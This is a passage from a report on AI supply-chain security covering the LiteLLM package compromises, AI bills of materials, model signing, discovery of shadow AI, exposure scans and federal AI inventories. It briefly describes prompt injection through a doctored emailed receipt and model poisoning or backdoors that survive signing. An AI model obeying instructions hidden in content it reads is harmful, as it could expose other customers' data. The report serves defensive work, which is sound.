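The AI keys may not be the most valuable things on the machine, though. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the August dataset contained OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, Amazon cloud keys from 320 and private cryptographic keys from 480. Most of this data probably came from build systems that ran Trivy, so a server running LiteLLM might have a higher proportion of AI keys. Still, an organisation that replaced only its AI keys after the attack would have left much of the risk in place.

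### Why it was hard to know who was affected

A program's direct dependencies, the packages its developers chose, have dependencies of their own, which the developers may never have heard of. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. According to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026), 1,671 of these set no version limits. Anyone who installed one of the 2,054 while the malicious versions were available could have received the malware without choosing LiteLLM.

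A correct list of a project's dependencies can miss a compromise elsewhere on the same machine, as FutureSearch's experience shows. The company's main project used LiteLLM 1.70.4, a safe version, and its settings ruled out the malicious ones. But the engineer's code editor, Cursor, automatically started an old plugin that also needed LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the plugin had no version limit, so the editor's installer downloaded the newest release. A check of the main project would have missed this malicious release, which was sending the engineer's passwords from the laptop.

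Removing the package once wasn't always enough. When the engineer reopened Cursor, the malicious package ran again, and he had to check for leftover copies. Many build systems, however, run on temporary machines that disappear when the job ends, so a company has to search old logs for evidence of what those machines installed.

The confusion over the 40 minutes had practical consequences. LiteLLM advised users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, a sensible margin, but one of the search scripts on the same page stopped at 12:44 by default, about 27 minutes before the quarantine by PyPI's timing. A company that changed only the date in the script could have missed the last affected installations and concluded that it was safe.

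### A second compromise in October

LiteLLM's developers responded to the March attack by separating the steps of their build system and replacing long-lived publishing keys with temporary ones. But on 21 October, attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The security company Wiz said it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to.

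Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this attack to a key that a developer accidentally made public in May. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. Trivy's team made a similar mistake on 1 March. Both teams found the problem and decided on a fix, but neither made sure the fix was complete, which is the purpose of the last step in the posture cycle.

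The first malicious LiteLLM releases, in March, bypassed the project's official release process, and its official container images were safe. The October release went through the official process and also reached the container images, so those clues from March did not help identify it.

Delaying installation of new releases would have worked both times. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore versions less than, for example, three days old, and it removed or blocked all three malicious LiteLLM releases within about three hours. The insurer would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which it can't safely delay for three days. It would also be relying on someone else to find the malware in that time, which happened in March because the malware crashed a laptop.

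## Bills of materials and signatures for models

After the LiteLLM attacks, a company with a good list of its software could identify the machines that had installed the malicious versions. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends that kind of list to models and datasets. Model signing lets users check that a model's files are the ones its developer released. Both provide evidence of provenance, but users have to trust the developer for much of what an AIBOM contains.

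### What an AIBOM records

Most AIBOMs use either CycloneDX, developed by OWASP, or SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs). *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for licensing and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. It also describes how a working group added AI to SPDX 3.0, which came out in April 2024. The group kept 36 of the 103 fields it considered. It made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, because it cared more about adoption than completeness.

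CycloneDX treats a model as a component, like a software package. Many models have no version number, so OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying a model on Hugging Face by its name and commit (the identifier for one saved state of the repository). Each file can have its own entry. The guide's example, Alibaba's Qwen-7B, includes configuration_qwen.py, so readers can see that the model comes with Python code that someone should review. Datasets have separate entries, which the model's entry refers to. The model's entry also lists its base model as an ancestor under "pedigree".

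SPDX connects models and datasets through named relationships. The insurer's chatbot model would be "descendantOf" its base model and "trainedOn" the support conversations. SPDX also requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for each model. The declared licence comes with the model, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. The two could differ if, for example, someone fine-tuned a restrictively licensed model and published the result under a permissive licence.

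Suppose the insurer's base model is Qwen-7B. A short entry for the fine-tuned version might contain the following (the fine-tuned model's details are invented).

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | claims-chat, commit 4d1e09b | Tool |
| File hashes | One for each file | Tool, if it has the files |
| Architecture | QWenLMHeadModel | Tool, from the configuration file |
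| Ancestor | Qwen/Qwen-7B, commit ef3c5c9 | Tool, if the training software recorded it; otherwise the developer |
| Licence | The base model's licence | Tool can copy it; a person has to decide whether it applies |
| Training dataset | Two years of support conversations | Developer |
| Data sensitivity | Customers' personal data | Developer |
| Intended use | Answering policy questions and opening claims | Developer |
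| Known limitations | Unreliable in languages other than English | Developer |

Anyone with the files can check the first three rows. The rest depend mainly on what the developer chose to write down, and a record that left out the ancestor would still be valid.

The ancestor may be the most useful entry in an emergency. If researchers found a backdoor in one version of Qwen-7B, the insurer could search its AIBOMs for models that descend from that version, but only if the entries give the version. The CycloneDX guide's example of a fine-tuned Llama model names the base model but not its commit, so a search could identify the base model but not whether a bad version of it was used.

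### How complete the records are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. They started with 2.9 million models and kept those with more than 100 downloads, so the results cover only the most downloaded 3%, approximately. A free OWASP tool read each model's public page and files, wrote a CycloneDX record and scored it out of 100.

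The tool divides the fields into five categories. It gives up to 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic details of the model, 30 for model-card information (such as training data and limitations) and 10 for links to outside sources. The calculation is:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × category weight

total = sum of category scores × penalty factor

The penalty is 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. Missing five or more "important" fields adds another 5%.

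The average score was 54.3, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete, though that seems generous. Every record got the full 20 points for required fields, but those fields describe the AIBOM itself, such as its format and serial number, and the tool fills them in. A model with the lowest result in each category would score 49.1 points before penalties and 46.6 after the 5% penalty, which matches the lowest score in the study. The average model therefore scored less than eight points above one with almost no documentation.

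The results for individual fields are more informative than the total.

| Field | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations or performance metrics | 0% |

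Nearly every record had a filled description field, but only 211 of those fields contained more than placeholder text. A score that counts filled fields gives placeholders the same credit as real descriptions.

The zeros are probably due more to the tool's limits than to missing documentation. The tool found performance metrics for none of 97,940 models, but Hugging Face's own data includes evaluation results for some models, so the tool presumably didn't check where those results are stored. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear, and some developers will have documented more than it found. The field-by-field results also leave out the base model, so they don't show how often the insurer could trace a model's ancestry.

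Smaller studies have had similar trouble. Erfan and colleagues write that the developers of ALOHA, another AIBOM generator, tried it on 312 models and reported incomplete metadata and inconsistent model cards.

Models with better documentation in one area tended to have it in others. Among those that listed both a paper and a dataset, 49% also described technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither. Listing both is therefore a quick sign of a careful developer, though it doesn't show that a model is safe.

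The 269 models with the top score, 68.7, are mostly well-known models and models derived from them, including many compressed copies that other people have uploaded. An attacker could upload a malicious copy with the same documentation, and it would get the same score.

### What governments ask for

The US cyber agency CISA argued in 2023 that AI is software, so software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover models and their data. In June 2025, Germany's cyber agency, BSI, and its G7 partners took up the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a list of "minimum elements" in May 2026. Germany and Italy led the work, and CISA and the European Commission took part.

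The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, it includes details such as the producer, version, hash, licence, training methods and known limitations, and the earlier models it came from. For each dataset, it covers where the data came from, how the developer processed it and whether it contains personal or other sensitive information. The list supplements an ordinary SBOM for the system's software.

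The working group also considered including a system's level of autonomy, which would help show how much damage a compromise could do. OWASP's AIVSS includes autonomy in its scoring. The group decided against making it a separate element, partly because countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

The minimum elements are optional, and Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency* that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some elements too open-ended for a machine-readable record. "Security controls", for example, could cover anything from encryption to a lock on the server room. They propose starting with a shorter list and adding harder items later, such as a dataset's country of origin and processing history. The Hugging Face results support a shorter list, since developers often omit even a dataset's name. But a buyer can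 still use the G7's longer list to decide what to ask a supplier.

In July 2026, CISA, BSI and other agencies issued new guidance for ordinary software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It replaces a US list from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule. Its Annex IV sets out the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including their software components, training methods, datasets and data provenance. Friedman and Leiserson note that the annex doesn't require an AIBOM, so a company could provide the same information in an ordinary document. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) distinguishes the voluntary G7 guidance from parallel duties under the Act, which will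 be binding once they take effect. The firm adds that following the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties.

Friedman and Leiserson don't think governments should require AIBOMs before people agree on what one contains. They suggest that regulators and customers first require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. Other fields offer precedents. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its format, and a US law passed in 2022 requires government contractors to certify that they don't use certain hardware from three Chinese companies. Similarly, after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, a contractor with good AI records could quickly find out which of its systems used Claude.

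The insurer can put the questions in its contract with a supplier without waiting for a law, although it would then be relying on the supplier's answers. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this weakness and suggest that contract law and outside certification could reduce it.

### How model signing works

The team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes in explaining why models need signatures. In between, the files may pass through a hub, a company's internal storage and several servers, and someone could alter them at any point. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for detecting such changes, works in four steps.

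1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. Changing even one character in a file gives it a completely different hash.
2. The software writes a list, or manifest, that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. The developer signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
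4. Before loading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected developer.

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the chat template in the insurer's copy of a signed model. The check fails because the template's hash no longer matches the list. If the attacker also updates the hash in the list, the developer's signature no longer matches the list. The attacker could sign the new list with another key, and that signature would be valid, but it wouldn't be the developer's. The insurer therefore has to tell its software whose signature to expect, because software that accepts any valid signature would accept the attacker's.

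Developers can sign a model with a company certificate or with a private key, whose signatures users check with the matching public key. They can also use Sigstore, a free signing service, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that signing and checking each take one command. To check a signature, the user enters the expected identity and the company that vouches for it, such as the developer's login provider.

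Sigstore also records each signature in a public, append-only log. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the user's software can confirm that a signature is in the log, and developers should watch the log for signatures they didn't make. An unexpected entry could be the first sign that somebody has taken over a developer's account, but it would appear only after the attacker had signed something.

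The list has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a developer signs only some files, such as the weights, but not the templates and other supporting files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper reports that developers on open model hubs rarely do this. They tend to treat templates and configuration files as things that users will edit.

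### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA, the clearest example of a company that signs its models, has built OMS into the publishing process for all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. HiddenLayer, which helped to develop the format, says Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting it. The July 2026 outline of an OpenSSF podcast episode, *Signing the Future* (2026), listed Kaggle and NVIDIA as early successes and mentioned a "path to PyTorch".

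Fewer users seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that even for NVIDIA's signed models, enforcing a signature check when a server downloads one "remains manual". The paper describes an exception in a Red Hat product, which can add a signature check before a model server starts, but only if an administrator has labeled that server. In public code on GitHub, none of the common ways of loading flagged models included a provenance check.

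Verification is a weak point in model signing because a signature protects only the users who check it. A developer can sign a model once for everyone, but each user has to check the signature separately. Libraries that load models could help by checking signatures automatically, though they would also need a rule for the many models that have none. Refusing all unsigned models would block most of what people download, while accepting them all would let an attacker avoid the check by removing the signature.

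Even if its base model is unsigned, the insurer can get much of the benefit by signing the versions in its register of approved models and having its servers check for that signature. The check would detect changes to the approved files, even if the person who altered them also changed the hashes in the register, but it wouldn't show who made the base model.

### What each kind of evidence proves

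A signature shows that the files haven't changed since a known party signed them, but not that the model is safe or that the developer trained it as described. A signed model can still contain a backdoor, and a signed pickle file can still run malicious code, so the insurer should scan and test signed models too.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is the same as the one that produced the hash | Who made it |
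| Valid signature on every file | Nobody has changed the files since a known party signed them | Whether the model is safe, and how the developer trained it |
| AIBOM | What its author states about the model | Whether the statements are true or complete |
| Signed AIBOM | Who made the statements, and that nobody has altered them since | Whether the statements are true or complete |
| Signed record made during training | Which data and settings the training system used, if the system itself is trustworthy | Whether the data was free of planted examples |

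An AIBOM's author may not be the model's developer, which is why the G7 list has separate entries for the two. The OWASP tool can generate a record for any public model, but the record repeats what is on the model's page, and signing it would prove only who ran the tool.

The "known party" may also have lost control of its systems. Requiring a signature from LiteLLM's official release process might have stopped the malicious March releases, which bypassed that process. But if the process had signed everything it produced, the malicious October release would have had a genuine signature.

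Records made during training come closest to showing how a model was made. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which writes and signs an AIBOM while the model trains, including hashes of what went into it. Other systems use protected hardware to make false records harder to produce. These methods improve on relying on the developer's memory because they record the process automatically. They can't help with models already trained without them, and an accurate record of a dataset doesn't reveal whether the data was poisoned.

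A developer's signature also stops applying when someone modifies the model. Many people run quantized models, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Quantizing a model produces different files, so their hashes don't match the developer's signed list. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Whoever quantized the model can sign the new files and list the original as their ancestor, but the signature doesn't prove that the files came from it. If the conversion always gives identical results, a user could repeat it and compare the hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to check this way, because the user would need the training data and a run that produced exactly the same weights.

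### Stale records, secret data and hosted models

An AIBOM describes one version of a model and can be out of date by the next release. If it includes the hash of the weights, the insurer can check whether that hash matches the model in use. But a matching hash doesn't mean that the rest of the record is current, because someone may have found a new weakness in the unchanged model or edited a system prompt that the record doesn't cover. An AIBOM is therefore only useful in a running organisation if somebody keeps it up to date. The G7 working group also warns that an AIBOM is not enough by itself, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security alerts.

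Secrecy is harder to deal with. Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the origin of the data will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the field and mark it as a "known unknown". Customers could then see the gap, and requiring every developer to admit such gaps might make the industry more open. They also suggest that a customer could accept a certificate or an outside assessment on a specific point. For example, a European company might want assurance that a developer followed privacy rules when collecting its data, but not need to see the data itself.

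That would work for a question somebody knows to ask in advance. But if researchers later discovered that a public dataset contained planted examples, the insurer couldn't tell from a "known unknown" whether its model had been trained on that dataset. Only the developer could answer, by checking its own records.

Customers of hosted models never have the model files. Under the G7 list, authors who lack access to a model's file should mark its hash as unknown. The insurer's AIBOM might then give a supplier, a model name and a date, and the supplier could replace the model without changing any of those entries. The supplier could sign its files and check them every time it loaded them, but the insurer couldn't see the check or confirm that the model answering its customers had passed it.

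Agents also change while they work, in ways a fixed list can't track. Friedman and Leiserson note that modern systems may bring in outside data, call new tools and create temporary agents. They accept that an AIBOM can't capture what such a system is doing at a given moment, and they describe monitoring methods as promising but too new to require of everyone. An AIBOM can still list the model, software and permanent tools that the insurer's chatbot starts with. The insurer could also run its own test questions every few days to check for changes a supplier makes to a hosted model without notice.

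## How organisations find the AI systems they run

The insurer can write an AI bill of materials only for a system it knows about. Suppose a claims handler uses an AI coding tool to build an assistant in an afternoon. The assistant opens the hotel receipts that customers email in, compares them with the policy and drafts a decision on each claim. Six colleagues start using it, but nobody tells the security team, which makes it shadow AI. It sends customers' personal data to a model that nobody has assessed.

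Wiz reports that 25% of organisations do not know which AI services they are running. Wiz sells a product that addresses this problem, so it benefits from a high figure. But the true share could be higher, because organisations that wrongly believe their lists are complete probably wouldn't report a problem.

### Seven places to look

Cloud account records are the easiest place to start. They list every service that an account runs, so a security tool with permission to read them can pick out the AI services. Microsoft's *Enable Defender for Cloud AI security posture management* describes a product that does this continuously for Azure's AI services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and for agents built with two Microsoft tools. Microsoft rates the setup effort as medium, partly because customers have to change permissions in their Amazon accounts. It rates the effect on users as low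 because the product examines infrastructure. But the insurer's cloud accounts have no record of the claims handler's assistant, because she pays for a hosted model with her own card and runs the assistant on her laptop.

Scanning a company's repositories for AI libraries and model names can reveal a system before anyone uses it. Snyk's *AI-BOM and the Future of AI Security Posture Management* (2025) says that existing customers can generate an AIBOM from code they have already connected, with no further setup. It also says that ordinary dependency tracking misses some models, for example when someone pastes in a key for a hosted model and connects the model to a tool server on their own machine. Snyk says its product can find such models by scanning agents and tool servers as well as code. A scan of repositories alone would miss the receipts assistant, because the handler never uploaded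 her script. Scanning code intrudes little on staff, but engineers have to work out which findings are live systems and which are abandoned experiments.

Network logs would probably reveal an employee's regular use of an outside AI model. Many companies send staff web traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on and records them, and the log would show her laptop contacting the model provider hundreds of times a day. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps lists the apps it discovers in a dashboard, gives each app in its catalogue a risk score, and lets administrators block apps. Because web traffic is encrypted, the log normally shows which site the employee contacted but not what she sent, so a customer's medical letter would be hard to tell from a request for a recipe. The company could decrypt the traffic, but that would intrude much more on privacy. With or without decryption,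 it would miss phones on mobile networks, and it could easily miss AI features inside ordinary software that connect to the same address as the rest of the program.

Software that manages staff computers can list installed programs, browser extensions and running processes, so it can find a model that runs on a laptop without contacting the internet. It might also have found the old editor plugin that brought the malicious LiteLLM release to FutureSearch. The receipts assistant would appear only as a Python process, like any other script, unless the software also read the handler's files. Reading those files would be even more intrusive, and the software would still not cover personal computers.

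The assistant needs permission to read the claims mailbox. When the handler clicks "Allow", the insurer's account system records the assistant's name, who approved it and what data it may read. Administrators can check these records without looking at anyone's browsing. The records don't show whether the assistant still uses its access, and they don't cover anything that staff paste into a chatbot by hand. Cancelling the permission takes seconds, but it would also stop the work of seven people.

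A model gateway, such as LiteLLM, is a single point through which a company's programs reach AI models. Its log can show which team sent each request, to which model and at what cost. The log covers only the traffic that people choose or are forced to send through the gateway, so it misses a script that calls the provider directly. A gateway also attracts attackers. Microsoft (2026) points out that, besides the providers' keys, LiteLLM may hold database passwords and records of the keys issued to users.

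Runtime traces record each step an assistant takes, such as opening a receipt, looking up a policy and writing a draft. They are the best evidence of what it does with its access, including whether a doctored receipt caused it to open another customer's file. But somebody has to set up tracing for each system, so traces are of little use for finding unknown systems. Traces also create another copy of customers' data that the insurer has to protect.

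Moving a system changes what each source reveals about it. Suppose the IT department hears about the assistant and moves it to the company's cloud account without telling the security team.

| Source | While it runs on the laptop | After the move to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account records | Nothing | The server and its access rights |
| Source code | Nothing | Model name and libraries, if IT stores the code in a repository |
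| Web-proxy logs | Frequent connections to a model provider | Possibly nothing, as cloud servers may not use the staff proxy |
| Staff computers | A Python process | Nothing |
| App permissions | Access to the claims mailbox | The same access, perhaps under a new name |
| Model gateway | Nothing | Every request, if IT sends them through it |
| Runtime traces | Nothing | Every step, if IT sets up tracing |

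An insurer that bought only a cloud discovery tool would have missed the assistant while it ran on the laptop, when it was least protected.

### What staff may object to

A proxy log set up to find AI tools also records visits to health sites, trade unions and job advertisements. The handler may reasonably object to that, and may also fear punishment for using a tool that saved the company time. Her objection affects the search because people who expect trouble can switch to their own phones, which the insurer's records don't cover. But customers also have an interest in the search, because they never agreed to have their medical letters sent to a supplier that nobody had checked.

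The law also limits what the insurer can do. EU data-protection rules let an employer collect personal data only for a specific purpose, and only as much as it needs for that purpose. In Germany, a works council has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

The insurer could start with cloud records, code and app permissions, which reveal little about anyone's private life. If it still needs the proxy logs, software could discard everything except connections to a published list of AI services, and report totals by department. The security team would ask for a name only where customer data seemed to be involved. Letting staff declare their tools without penalty for a few weeks might uncover more than any of these methods, and would cost very little.

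Wiz argues that shadow AI is hardest to eliminate when developers have easy access to unapproved tools and no clear path to approved ones. The same seems true of claims handlers. If the insurer blocks the receipts assistant without offering a replacement, the seven people who use it will have a reason to hide the next tool they adopt.

### Joining the records into a map

To decide which system to fix first, the insurer needs a list of its systems, along with what each one can access and who can access it. Those access details are usually in different records.

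After the assistant moves to the cloud, the account records show a server that calls a particular model and runs under a particular identity, the account a program uses to prove who it is. The access settings show that this identity can read the claims database. A scan of the database finds medical letters in it. The network settings give the server a public address. Each record shares a name or number with another, so software can join them into a map, with a line wherever one thing can reach another:

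internet → server and model → identity → claims database

According to Microsoft, engineers using its product search for AI workloads and models with the cloud security explorer. Another feature, attack path analysis, looks for routes an attacker could take from a first foothold to an AI system. Microsoft singles out fine-tuning and "grounding" (linking a model to specific data, such as an insurer's policies) as stages at which data might be exposed.

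The map ranks problems by what an attacker could reach through them. In Wiz's example, a misconfigured API matters far less on a development model than on a live one with access to sensitive data. The map therefore shows exposure and possible damage, two of the things that separate risk from severity, but someone still has to judge how likely an attack is. Neither of Microsoft's guides gives a formula for the ranking, so a customer would have to test it on a few cases where the right order is obvious.

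Breaking any one link closes an attacker's route. Before a system goes live, Microsoft's product checks its configuration files for several safeguards that do this. One is a private endpoint, which lets a server reach an AI service without using a public address. Another is a managed identity, which lets a program log in to other services without a stored key that somebody could steal.

But such a map can be badly wrong about an AI agent. If the insurer removes the server's public address, the route from the internet disappears and the assistant drops down the ranking. A stranger can still email a receipt with hidden instructions, and the assistant that reads it still has the same access to the claims database. The map has to treat the mailbox as a way in. It also has to distinguish a link that doesn't exist from one that nobody has recorded. If the insurer never connected its access settings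 to the map, the assistant would seem to have no access to data and would rank near the bottom.

### What internet scans count

Researchers can also look for AI systems from outside by scanning the whole internet, much as rating firms scan individual suppliers. Most published counts come from companies that sell security products. The counts differ by a factor of about ten, largely because the scanners looked for different things over different periods.

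| Scan | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mysterium VPN, September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, over 293 days | Computers running Ollama | 175,000 |
| Comparison of two scanners, 11 May 2026 | Ollama deployments | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Censys, July 2026 | Servers with AI-related software | 267,915 |

Mysterium's result comes from *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). An endpoint is an address at which a program answers requests. Only 2% of the exposed endpoints, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which normally means that the server requires a login before it returns anything. Since the total includes these gated endpoints, "exposed" must have meant reachable from the internet rather than open to anyone. The lack of a gate also doesn't prove that a stranger can get in, because many web applications load a page first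 and ask for a password there.

The security company Intruder counted reachable servers separately from those that required no login. Marr reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that of more than 5,200 reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, 1,652 (32%) required no login. For Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of such models, the figure was 24 out of more than 12,000 (0.2%). The default settings probably explain most of the difference. Open WebUI requires accounts unless somebody turns them off, while Ollama leaves access control to whoever runs it. Across the four products for which Marr gives figures, about 9% of the reachable servers were open, far below the 98% that Mysterium's result could be misread as showing.

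A login gives little protection if the key is easy to guess. Wiz tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 accepted "sk-1234", an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). A scan that only checked for a login would have counted all 294 as protected.

SentinelLABS, a research team at the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps the internet, found 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. The Biggish reports that the team watched for 293 days, and "exposed" meant publicly accessible at some point in that time. longform.social put the number of Ollama deployments on a single day in May 2026 at 25,000 to 30,000. The two results may well be compatible, because many machines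 come and go over ten months, and a computer on a home connection can change its address and be counted again.

Finding an exposed server is easier than finding its owner. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* traces 32% of the Ollama hosts to the largest cloud providers and another 32% to telecom and home networks, and notes that the split depends on how the networks are classified. The insurer could find the receipts assistant by scanning its own addresses if IT gave the assistant a public one, but the scan would miss a copy that the handler ran on her home connection.

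Censys' count is the broadest. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release*, reports that the total rose 63% in nine months, from 164,088. An earlier preview by Censys (2026) gave more than 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000. The final total is about 9% lower, but the growth rate is almost the same, so the rate looks more reliable than the total. Censys notes that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

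Some of these servers look dangerous. The largest group, 113,926, ran n8n, the automation tool that stores passwords. Censys could read the version number on 89% of them, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Like Black Kite's ratings, the 76% figure is inferred from version numbers. Censys suspects that many owners don't know the software is there, since an AI coding tool lets a developer set up a server in an afternoon.

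The insurer's own cyber insurer may find AI systems that the insurer does not yet know it runs. Hinton notes that a proposal form captures only what the applicant knows and declares. Hinton also notes that the risk firm KYND launched a service in September that looks for AI in an organisation's external systems without asking the organisation.

### What the US government's list leaves out

The US government instead uses self-reporting. Since 2020, it has required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), directs agencies to list each use individually, including those in development, bought from a supplier or recently retired. When in doubt, agencies should include the use.

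Agencies need to make only one declaration for each of twenty common uses, such as summarising reports, writing code and unlocking phones by face, unless they judge a particular use to be high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is most basic research. Agencies may keep some entries off the public list, but not to avoid embarrassment.

The 2025 federal list has 3,611 individual AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, because they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses 1,757, and the 69% increase is consistent with the total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*.

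Much of the reported growth isn't new AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed its reporting, not its strategy or use of AI. Without NASA's increase, the total would have risen about 51% from 2,133. The total also isn't a count of running systems, since about 9% of the entries are retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were pilots or not yet in use. A chatbot for 10,000 employees, on the other hand, may appear only as a tick next to a common use.

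In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the 126 active AI uses on the IRS's internal list as of June 2025. It found at least one problem with 62 entries. More than a quarter didn't state the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth didn't give the system's status or stage.

The omissions are more serious. The IRS list had left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials didn't know that ID.me used any. It also lacked several tools that criminal investigators use to gather online information. The officials responsible for the missing entries knew that the IRS had rules on AI but didn't know that the rules covered AI from contractors. Investigators also worried about revealing their methods to colleagues outside law enforcement. GAO proposed a brief entry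 on the main list and a separate, more detailed list with restricted access. This arrangement might also suit a company's fraud team.

Other entries were added late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot possible insider threats, but the system did not appear on the list until June 2025, 31 months later. Eleven uses took at least a year to appear.

An organisation can also look for such gaps by reviewing its contracts, which none of the seven technical searches covers. As of May 2025, the IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. Officials pointed out that a keyword search could miss contracts that describe a result without mentioning AI. GAO noted that the IRS already had AI software, included on the list, that could search the full text of its contracts.

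Other agencies have had similar problems. GAO reviewed 23 agencies' AI inventories for 2022 and recommended that 15 of them update theirs. The Small Business Administration hadn't reported consistently either, according to a separate GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026). The agency had used AI since at least 2021 and had an unpublished internal list of 21 uses in 2024, but FedScoop reports that it didn't comply with the public reporting law until spring 2026.

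### Estimating what nobody has found

An organisation that runs two independent searches for its AI systems can estimate how many both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose that code scans find 120 AI systems at the insurer's parent company, network logs find 90, and 60 are in both. The company then knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 systems. Of the 90 in the network logs, the code scans had found 60, or two-thirds. If code scans find two-thirds of all systems, then 120 is two-thirds of the total:

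estimated total = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

About 30 systems would remain unseen. The estimate depends on the two sources missing systems independently, so that a system absent from the code scans is just as likely as any other to be in the network logs. Often it isn't. A project run by the IT department has its code in a repository and its traffic on the company network. A tool that a claims handler built for herself may have neither. Here is a company that would get exactly the same search results:

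| | IT projects | Staff-built tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Found by code scans | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Found by network logs | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Found by both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 96 | 100 |

This company has 100 unseen systems, not 30, and 96 of them are staff-built tools, the ones it most needs to find. Estimating each group separately would give the right answer here (90 × 60 ÷ 54 = 100 and 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150). In practice, a company may not know which groups matter, and an overlap of six is so small that chance could change the result a lot.

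The estimate can also be too high. The receipts assistant appeared in the proxy logs while it ran on a laptop, but it appeared in the code only after IT moved it. If many systems are like that, few will appear in both sources, regardless of how many remain unseen. With 30 systems in both sources instead of 60, the estimate would double to 360.

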